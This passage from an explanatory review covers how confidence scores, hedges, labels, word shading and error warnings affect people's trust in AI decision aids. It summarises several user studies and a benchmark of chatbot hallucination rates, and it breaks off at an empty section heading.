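Generalising makes much less sense when two systems share little beyond the label "AI". A chatbot's invented court case is poor evidence about a system that reads mammograms, if developers trained that system on different data and tested it on mammograms. Those test results would be a much better guide, and a radiologist who distrusts the system because of the chatbot may reject correct findings.

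## Confidence scores that do not match accuracy

Some decision aids give each answer a confidence score, the aid's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. These scores can save users a lot of work. Someone with 100 answers to review can accept the ones marked 95% and check the ones marked 55%.

This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the aid is right. For example, 80% of the answers marked 80% should be right. Users notice a mismatch most easily when a wrong answer has a high score (a confident error) or a right answer has a low score (an unconfident correct answer). A single confident error doesn't prove that the scores are off, because one in twenty answers marked 95% should be wrong.

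### Measuring the mismatch

Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort an aid's answers into groups with similar scores and find the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share of right answers − average confidence score|

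Suppose an aid gives 60 answers a confidence score of 90% and gets 45 of them right (75%), and gives another 40 answers a score of 60% and gets 26 of them right (65%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the 100 answers gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so two aids with the same error can harm users in opposite ways. The table shows what happens to someone who believes the scores, accepts every answer marked 80% or more and checks the rest.

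| | Aid that says 90% and is right 60% of the time | Aid that says 60% and is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What the user does with 100 answers | Accepts them all | Checks them all |
| Harm to the user | 40 wrong answers accepted | 90 right answers checked needlessly |

If each check takes five minutes, the underconfident aid wastes seven and a half hours. Losing that time would be far less serious than 40 unnoticed errors in medical diagnoses, but more serious than the same number in film recommendations.

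A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are useful. An aid that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence score of 70% has an expected calibration error of 0, but its scores don't help users decide which answers to check.

### Five confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to test how a few misleading confidence scores affect people's later decisions. Each participant saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and confidence score. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they had won or lost. The questions were fictional and lacked key information, so participants couldn't know the answers or look them up, and the confidence score was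 their only useful clue.

In normal trials, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its right answers had scores between 45% and 85%, and its wrong answers had scores between 20% and 55%. A control group of 39 people saw only normal trials. Another 30 people saw ten normal trials, then five confident errors with scores of at least 70%, then 45 more normal trials. A further 40 people saw the same sequence, but with five right answers with scores of 40% or less in place of the confident errors.

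The group that saw five confident errors bet 5 cents on average and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. Unconfident correct answers lowered bets less than confident errors did, but they reduced earnings nearly as much. After the misleading trials, participants earned 4.0 cents per trial if they had seen confident errors and 4.2 if they had seen unconfident correct answers, compared with 5.2 in the control group. Over the remaining 45 trials, the confident errors cost each person about 54 cents.

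The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. The table shows earnings from trial 19 onward, after the errors had ended for every group.

| Confident errors | Change in bets after the errors (cents) | Average bet up to trial 40, and after it (cents) | Correct judgements up to trial 40, and after it | Earnings per trial (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 6.6, 6.8 | 92%, 92% | 5.3 |
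| 1 | −0.5 | 6.2, 6.4 | 87%, 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9, 5.9 | 84%, 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4, 5.3 | 86%, 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5, 5.5 | 80%, 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6, 5.8 | 72%, 84% | 2.9 |

The drop in bets after a single confident error was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but only 27 people were in that group, so a small effect is still possible. Bets fell further with three and five errors, but not with seven or nine. Earnings kept falling, mainly because people who had seen more errors became worse at judging which answers were right.

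People's judgement later improved more than their bets did. After trial 40, those who had seen five confident errors judged the answers almost as well as the control group (90% versus 92%) but still bet 1.5 cents less. This caution cost them money because the scores were again as informative as at the start, but they could not know that the confident errors would not return. The control group also bet less than the full 10 cents, although someone who is right 90% of the time earns the most on average by always betting the full amount.

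These bets measure participants' trust in their own judgement of the AI, which could be that it was wrong, so a low bet shows doubt about how to read the confidence scores more than doubt about the AI's answers.

The expected calibration error barely differed between the conditions with and without misleading trials. Dhuliawala and colleagues report values between 0.28 and 0.30. (They print these as percentages, but the way they generated the scores implies fractions.) The value is high even for the control group because the normal scores were not calibrated in the strict sense. Every normal answer marked above 55% was right, and every one marked below 45% was wrong. Participants could do well by learning that rule. The confident errors broke it, which is probably why they hurt participants, since the scores had never matched the AI's accuracy.

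Past experience also predicted bets better than the score on the screen did. A statistical model that used only the current score missed the actual bet by 2.9 cents on average, hardly better than a model that always predicted the same bet, which missed by 3.2 cents. Adding each person's history reduced the error to 2.0 cents. Part of this improvement must come from stable habits, because some people bet cautiously throughout.

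Doubt about the scores also spread from one subject to another. For 62 more participants, the researchers mixed trivia and mathematics questions and put the confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. More than half of the effect carried over, although each question had a subject label.

### Noticing that the scores are off

Participants in the betting game learned the correct answer after every question. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice miscalibration without that feedback. They asked 126 people to identify whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw an AI system's suggestion and confidence score, and chose again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence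 score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People working alone correctly identified about 65% of the photos.

After ten practice photos, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one chose the right description, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most of them believed the scores were accurate. They had little way to tell otherwise, because a gap of 10 percentage points amounts to one answer in ten and nobody had told them which answers were right.

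In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants in advance how the AI's scores compared with its accuracy. These participants also received feedback on each practice photo and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. In both experiments, participants then identified 30 more photos without feedback.

| | Underconfident AI: not told, told | Well-calibrated AI: not told, told | Overconfident AI: not told, told |
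|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's predictions (1 to 7) | 4.99, 4.42 | 5.17, 5.01 | 5.22, 4.42 |
| Trust in its confidence scores (1 to 7) | 4.91, 4.26 | 5.11, 4.92 | 4.92, 4.18 |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 17%, 20% | 27%, 27% | 27%, 20% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 30%, 32% | 28%, 29% | 41%, 32% |
| Gain in accuracy from using the AI (percentage points) | 6.5, 7.0 | 11.9, 12.5 | 7.2, 8.0 |

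The switching rates look lower for correct advice because participants had often already chosen the correct city, so they could not switch to it. The rates are still useful for comparing the groups.

Without the extra information, miscalibrated scores changed what people did but not how much they said they trusted the AI, so a trust survey alone would not have detected the effect. People adopted more wrong answers from the overconfident AI than from the well-calibrated one, but no more right answers. With the underconfident AI, they passed up more right answers. In both cases, people gained much less from the AI than they would have with calibrated scores.

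With the extra information, about three-quarters of participants described the miscalibrated scores correctly. Their trust in the scores fell, as it should have, but so did their trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before. Participants accepted fewer of the overconfident AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones, so their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Trusting the AI less was most clearly a mistake when it was underconfident. The researchers had told these participants that an underconfident AI is right more often than its scores suggest. That should have made them more willing to accept its answers, but they rated its predictions 0.57 points lower than people who had not been told. Seeing the AI make errors in practice is unlikely to be the main reason for the fall in trust, because feedback had no significant effect on trust in the well-calibrated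 AI. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill, but they did not test this explanation. The two experiments ran one after the other with different people, so comparisons between them are weaker than comparisons within each.

Correcting an aid's scores may therefore be more useful than telling people the scores are wrong. A developer who knows that answers marked 90% are right 70% of the time can display 70% instead, so users don't have to convert the score themselves.

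### Learning to reinterpret the scores

People can sometimes learn to make this correction themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials to learn how an AI system's confidence scores related to its accuracy. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as most numerous and its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and received immediate feedback. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant.

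The AI was right half the time in all four conditions. The conditions differed only in the confidence scores it gave its right and wrong answers.

| Type of score | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Correct judgements in trials 1–10 | Correct judgements in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
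| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants could interpret overconfident and underconfident scores as well as they could standard ones. They mainly had to change the score above which they believed the AI, to about 75% for overconfident scores and 25% for underconfident ones. Reversed scores were much harder because a high score meant that the AI was probably wrong. Participants began by trusting high scores and did worse than chance.

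Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model that separates two parts of trust. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which is 0 for a probability of 50%, positive above that and negative below it:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of confidence score

Here *b* is the user's baseline trust in the AI, regardless of its confidence score, and *w* is the user's sensitivity to the scores. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value. If *w* is 0, the user ignores the scores, and if *w* is negative, the user treats a high score as a bad sign. The Beta model described earlier does not separate baseline trust from sensitivity, because it represents trust in the aid as a single estimate.

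Participants started with average values of about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. A person with these values expects the AI to be right 65% of the time when its score is 50%, and 89% of the time when its score is 90%. After each trial, both values change by the same kind of learning rule as in Strickland and colleagues' model. Here the surprise is the outcome minus the perceived accuracy:

new b = old b + learning rate for b × surprise

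new w = old w + learning rate for w × surprise × log-odds of confidence score

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to describe how animals learn to associate a signal with what follows it. Because of the last term, the user learns nothing about sensitivity from a score of 50%, whose log-odds are 0, and learns the most from extreme scores.

The learning rates differed for right and wrong answers.

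| Type of score | Rate for baseline trust: after right answer, after wrong answer | Rate for sensitivity: after right answer, after wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.29, 0.46 | 0.55, 0.05 |
| Underconfident | 0.51, 0.14 | 0.04, 0.49 |

Suppose the overconfident AI gives a wrong answer with a score of 90% to someone with the average starting values. The surprise is 0 − 0.89, so *b* falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and *w* from 0.69 to 0.59. The next time the person sees a score of 90%, they will expect the AI to be right 82% of the time instead of 89%. The error also makes them more doubtful of other scores. For a score of 50%, their expectation falls from 65% to 55%.

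Over 50 trials, baseline trust in the overconfident AI fell from 0.62 to −1.9, at which point a person would read a score of 50% as a 13% chance of being right. This drop was an improvement, because the AI was nearly always wrong when it gave that score. Sensitivity rose to nearly 3, so people relied more on the very high scores, which were nearly always correct. A single questionnaire rating of overall trust would have combined these opposite changes.

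Li and Steyvers also adapted the expected calibration error to measure users instead of the AI. In each group of confidence scores, they compared how often the AI was right with how often participants judged it to be right. This gap narrowed significantly in all four conditions, so trust moved closer to the AI's actual accuracy even when its scores were misleading.

Many people never learned to use the reversed scores. In that condition, 44% of participants correctly judged no more than 60% of the answers in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. The sensitivity of this 44% ended at about 0, which means they had stopped believing the scores without learning to read them backwards. Those who succeeded reached an average sensitivity of −2.15. They started with similar expectations but changed their sensitivity much faster, with a learning rate of 0.50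 after wrong answers, compared with 0.015 for those who failed.

These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose participants rarely noticed a mismatch, but the learning conditions were very different. Li and Steyvers gave feedback on all 50 trials and used scores so informative that a perfect strategy would have been right 97% of the time. Their participants also had nothing else to think about. A real aid's scores usually separate its right and wrong answers less clearly, and many users may never get the feedback needed to correct for a consistent bias in the scores.

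### How often leading models guess

Chatbots usually answer without giving a confidence percentage, so users may assume an answer is correct simply because the model gave one. When a model lacks the answer to a factual question, it can either indicate this or guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses a test to measure how often models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering.

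Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer. The current version of the test has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so the old and new scores are not directly comparable.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's current results page, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

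hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

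The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model answers correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. With both figures, readers can estimate what a user would see after asking 100 of the test's questions.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right answers | Wrong answers | Partly right or not attempted |
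|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has about five times the hallucination rate of Gemini 4 Carbon but gives only about two and a half times as many wrong answers, because there are far fewer questions it cannot answer. It also gives 21 more right answers, so someone who can easily check the answers may prefer it. Someone who cannot may be better off with a model that declines to answer more often.

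A user who sees Gemini 4 Argon leave half the questions without a full answer may think it less capable than a model that always answers, even though the answers it does give are more often right. The hallucination rate also does not measure how sure a model sounded when it was wrong. This matters because a guess with a clear warning is less likely to mislead than one stated as fact.

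## Hedges, warnings and other signs of doubt

An aid can signal doubt without giving a percentage. A chatbot can start an answer with "I'm not sure, but", which researchers call a hedge. Its designers can also add a "low confidence" label, shade the doubtful words or display a permanent notice that AI makes mistakes.

| Sign of doubt | What the user learns | What the user can misread |
|---|---|---|
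| Phrase in the answer | This answer is less certain than others | How much doubt the phrase expresses, or whether it is only politeness |
| Label or colour beside the answer | Roughly how confident the aid is in this answer | What "confidence" refers to |
| Mark on a word or claim | Where in the answer the doubt lies | An unmarked claim may look as if someone has checked it |
| General warning | The aid sometimes makes mistakes | The warning may look like a formality, or like a reason to doubt every answer equally |

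### "I'm not sure, but..."

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adapted its measures from *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment on hedges. In that experiment, 404 Americans answered eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Three groups saw answers from an AI search assistant, half of which were wrong, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could also search the web. In two of the groups with AI, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in general terms ("It's unclear, but").

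| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Desire to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| AI with general hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | |

First-person hedges made people less likely to agree with the AI and more likely to answer correctly. General hedges had smaller effects on both, and those effects could be due to chance.

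The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 52% of the time if it hedged and 44% if it did not. When it was right, the figures were 89% with a hedge and 92% without. People without the AI correctly answered 65% of the questions it got wrong, so the hedges removed only part of the harm.

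First-person hedges made people want to use the AI less but did not lower their ratings of its ability and honesty. Most participants in the two hedged groups (102 of 186) thought the AI hedged when it had trouble with a particular question, for instance because its sources conflicted. A few suspected that it hedged to seem more human or avoid liability, a belief that would give them little reason to check hedged answers more carefully than others.

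Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of trivia answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is large, even though a chatbot might use the two phrases interchangeably.

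Hedging can also make people learn less from right answers. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI reply. On a 100-point scale, beliefs moved toward the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged replies, 15.6 after plainly worded ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. The AI was always right about the factual claims, so resisting it on those was a mistake, but the averages also include opinions, which have no right answer.

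In the same experiment, people moved away from the AI's position after 23% of hedged replies and 18% of plainly worded ones. They misidentified which side the AI had taken in about a tenth of all cases, but hedging did not make this more common.

### Hedging everything or hedging the errors

A hedge is most useful when it makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. In each, a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, tried to pick it out of 24 pieces, many of which looked alike. The 210 participants read the conversation and decided whether to accept the AI's choice or challenge it, for example by asking it to explain. Only one group of participants could see the board. The AI picked the right piece about 36% of the time.

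| What participants saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and an exact description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

People accepted right and wrong choices equally often when they saw only the original message. An exact description helped them notice some errors, and hedges on wrong choices helped them reject more of those choices. But the researchers could put hedges on the wrong choices only because they had the right answers, which a real aid does not have.

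For a more realistic version, they had the model estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its estimates were spread over many pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong choices and 13 right ones. People accepted those 13 right choices 49% of the time with a hedge and 87% of the time without one. They also accepted the unhedged wrong choices slightly more often than the group that saw no hedges at all (62% versus 56%), perhaps because an answer without a hedge now seemed safer. These breakdowns are only descriptive, and chance could explain the overall differences between the two groups.

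Suppose an aid gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and users accept them at the rates in the middle three rows.

| Hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions (right accepted or wrong rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 17 | 68 |
| Aimed at errors | 52 | 11 | 71 |
| Based on the model's own uncertainty | 42 | 15 | 57 |

Hedges aimed at errors lead users to accept 3 fewer right answers and 6 fewer wrong ones. With hedges based on the model's uncertainty, users accept 13 fewer right answers and only 2 fewer wrong ones, which would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Total accepted answers fall from 72 to 63 with the first kind of hedge and to 57 with the second, so researchers who measure only agreement could mistake indiscriminate doubt for better judgement.

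Misplaced hedges seem to do less harm when users can check the answer. Participants in the 2024 experiment could look up a hedged answer and find that it was right, but most of those in the puzzle study could not see which piece the AI had chosen. In a live game, challenging a right choice might also add only one question.

Models may also express too little doubt. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the game's instructions with images of the board, GPT-4.1 requested clarification 3.5% of the time, GPT-5 16.7% and GPT-5.5 6.2%. All three made more mistakes when the board contained similar pieces, but their stated uncertainty hardly rose. They often assigned high confidence to the wrong lookalike, so a hedge based on the model's own uncertainty cannot flag such an error.

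### Percentages, labels and sentences

People disagree about what confidence percentages measure, even though percentages look more precise than words. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users in March 2025. Some took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who thinks "85% confident" means that the AI has already checked its answer will probably check it less than someone who expects 15 errors in 100 answers.

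In June 2025, the researchers showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some participants saw no sign of confidence, while others saw one of these:

- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- a "high" or "low" confidence label, either as plain text or in a more prominent bubble
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" or a suggestion to double-check
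- source icons alone

Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated it again. Before learning this, they trusted it most with the plain label and least with the percentage, but the difference was small. Most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Participants rated sentences with source icons highest for giving them enough information to judge the answer, and significantly higher than the bubble.

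The level of confidence had little effect on how accurate people thought an answer was. On a 5-point scale, they rated high-confidence answers 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62, which means even low-confidence answers seemed more accurate than not. The effect did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers, so signs of confidence could help people tell the two apart only when they happened to match the answer's accuracy. Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of sign no longer made a detectable difference to their trust.

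### Marks on words and claims

A single label on a long answer cannot show which claims are doubtful, so designers have tried marking the doubtful parts. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three levels of detail in marking doubt with 192 people. Participants answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, which was wrong on four of them. They could follow links in its answers or search the web.

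One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own percentage. A third saw words shaded in red, with a darker shade where the model had given the word a lower probability. A control group saw no sign of doubt.

| | No sign | Whole answer | Arguments | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
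| Followed a link | 56% | No clear change | 32% | No clear change |
| Searched the web | 34% | No clear change | 25% | No clear change |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or people's confidence in the AI's answers. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong. Perhaps the unshaded words reassured them. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

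Word shading is also easy to misread because it shows how predictable each word was, not whether the claim is true. A model may give "large" a low probability only because "big" would have fitted equally well. It may also give a high probability to every word of a false but familiar claim.

The diagram led people to check less outside the chat, although they agreed with the AI no more often than the control group. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people studied the diagram instead of looking for independent evidence. The diagram is a poor substitute for such evidence because the same model produced both the answer and the percentages. The diagram also lowered people's confidence in their own answers the most, while the bar lowered it less. This did not lead to better answers, although lower confidence can be an improvement when people are wrong a third of the time.

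The three displays differed in how they calculated uncertainty and how they looked, as well as in their level of detail, so the experiment cannot show that detail alone caused the effects. The researchers also left the model's tendency to be overconfident largely uncorrected, to reflect what current systems might show. Better estimates might have produced better decisions.

### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

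A general warning cannot identify which answers are wrong, but it may lead users to rely more on their own judgement. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. Participants judged whether images of fictional tissue samples contained more dark or light cells, which indicated whether the patient had a disease. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on all ten samples of one type. Participants then classified more samples without the AI.

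The table gives the share of mistakes on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Message | Mistakes with AI advice | Mistakes after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
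| 2 | Warning that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning as in Experiment 2 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, people followed wrong advice less often when they were warned. The evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct" is weak, because chance could explain the difference between those two groups. In the third experiment, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. Both groups that received advice made far more mistakes than people who worked alone.

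The warning in Experiment 3 may have helped people make fewer mistakes after the AI was switched off. At that point, people who had received the AI's advice without a warning still made significantly more mistakes than those who had never had its help, but those who had also been warned did not.

In Experiment 1, the messages did not make people noticeably worse at classifying samples on which the AI was right. Participants could see which colour was more common, so they could become more sceptical of the AI without rejecting its good advice. If users cannot judge the answer themselves, the same warning might lower acceptance of both right and wrong advice. Sessions in the later experiments lasted only about 14 minutes, so these experiments cannot show whether people still pay attention to a warning after seeing it every day for months.

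Better decisions did not always come with more accurate beliefs about the AI. In Experiment 1, the AI was wrong 17% of the time. People who received no message estimated 22% on average, closer than those told "20% wrong" (27%) or "80% correct" (35%). Yet the group that received no message made the most mistakes on the samples where the AI was wrong.

### Losing some trust now to keep more later

An aid that admits doubt can lose some trust immediately, as happened with first-person hedges in the 2024 experiment. But it might lose less trust if its answer proves wrong. In Li and Steyvers' learning model, an error lowers trust less when it is less surprising. The surprise is 0.9 for someone who was 90% sure the answer was right, but only 0.6 for someone who was 60% sure.

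The people Warren and colleagues interviewed expected to react this way. One said of a hypothetical mistake, "at least I understood that it was low confidence and it was incorrect". Another imagined a mistake made with high confidence and said, "I would probably not use AI again".

Their experiment comes closest to testing this directly. After participants learned whether a chatbot's answer was right, average trust fell by 0.57 points on a 5-point scale if the chatbot had shown high confidence and by 0.41 points if it had shown low confidence. However, these averages combine right answers, which raised trust, with wrong ones, which lowered it.

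A smaller fall in trust also does not prove that admitting doubt protected it, because signs of low confidence tended to make first impressions less favourable. If trust falls from 3.6 to 2.1 after a confident error and from 3.4 to 2.1 after a hedged one, the fall is smaller with the hedge, but both users end up with the same trust. The participants saw only one answer and never had to decide whether to follow the chatbot's next one.

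Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game provides indirect evidence over a longer period. Confident errors lowered people's bets, while errors with low confidence scores did not. But the people who saw confident errors also saw more errors in total, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of showing low confidence.

Whether hedging is worthwhile probably depends on how often hedged answers turn out to be wrong and whether users find out. A hedge can soften the loss of trust only when the answer is wrong and the user discovers the error, but it can reduce trust even when the answer is right. None of these experiments showed people the same series of right and wrong answers with and without hedges, then measured how much they trusted and used the aid afterwards. Such an experiment would directly test whether admitting doubt preserves trust in the long run.

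## Hidden reasoning, explanations and disclosed error rates

A confidence score or hedge applies to only one answer. To decide how much to trust the aid itself, a user may also want to know how often it is wrong, how it reaches its answers, where its facts come from and which cases it handles badly. Transparency covers all four, but an aid can offer one without the others. For example, a medical device may have a published error rate but give no reasons for its diagnoses, and a chatbot may explain every answer without linking to any sources.

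| What the user cannot see | How trust could fall too far | How trust could stay too high |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | After one visible mistake, the user may think the aid errs far more often than it does | The user may mistake a run of unnoticed errors for a good record |
| Reasons | A right answer that surprises the user may look like a mistake | The user cannot see the bad argument behind a wrong answer |
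| Sources | A true claim may look invented | The user cannot discover that a source doesn't exist or contradicts the answer |
| Known limits | A failure on an unusual case may make the whole aid look poor | The user may follow the aid on cases that it handles badly |

An error rate can mislead a user who doesn't also know the aid's limits. Suppose an aid identifies animals in 120 photos. It gets 98 of the 100 daytime photos right but only 10 of the 20 taken at night, so its overall accuracy is 90%. A user who knows only that figure will trust the aid slightly too little on daytime photos and far too much on night ones.

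### How often the aid errs, and why

Telling users why an aid might make mistakes can raise their trust in it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) describes three studies in which students looked at slides of army land and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave a verdict. The students first considered the aid reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Those who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

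Explaining why an aid makes errors can keep users from overreacting to one, because it helps them see which other cases are likely to be affected. Someone who knew that an aid sometimes mistakes a human-shaped shadow for a soldier could blame a false alarm on the shadow and keep trusting the aid in other cases. But the same explanation would apply whether the aid made this mistake on 5% of slides or 40%, so users who aren't also told the rate may be equally forgiving in either case.

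Disclosing an aid's error rate has also raised trust. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people to look for mines in sonar images of the seafloor. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Everyone used it at two settings, one of which produced more false alarms and fewer misses. The researchers told half of the participants the false alarm rate before each set of 100 images and did not tell the other half. The table shows the aid's performance at each setting, including how often it was right when it marked a mine and when it did not, calculated from the error counts.

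| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses on 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Aid's accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| How often an alarm was right | 87% | 79% |
| How often silence was right | 80% | 88% |
| Participants' average accuracy with the aid | 81% | 82% |

Participants who knew the false alarm rate trusted the aid more (p = 0.04). They didn't trust it noticeably less at the setting with more false alarms, which was reasonable, since the aid was equally accurate at both settings.

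Whether their higher trust was warranted is less clear. Knowing the rate didn't make people better at telling mines from other objects, but it did make their answers steadier. Uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms, while informed participants hardly changed. Both groups had little reason to value the aid, because after some practice participants were right 84% of the time without it, and they were significantly worse at detecting mines when they used the setting with more false alarms.

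The wording of the disclosure makes the rise in trust more surprising. The script gave false alarm rates of 12% and 24% "of the trials", but these were the rates for images without a mine. Across all images, the rates were 6% and 12%. Taken literally, the script overstated the aid's false alarm rates by a factor of two, yet informed participants trusted it more. They may have found the admission reassuring, or the warning may have made each false alarm less surprising. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

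A designer can also show users the aid's past record and let them judge its accuracy. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues tested this in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) with 16 staff at a German hospital, most of them ward managers who plan shifts. An AI system forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. Participants rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.0 out of 7 when they saw plain forecasts and 3.9 when shading showed the range of likely values. Confidence was 4.4 when they saw the shading and a comparison of the previous month's forecasts with actual outcomes, but the differences between this rating and the other two could be due to chance.

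Many participants misread the shading, which makes the fall in their confidence hard to interpret. The comparison with past results always came last, so practice may also have affected the final rating.

### Seeing the aid's calculations

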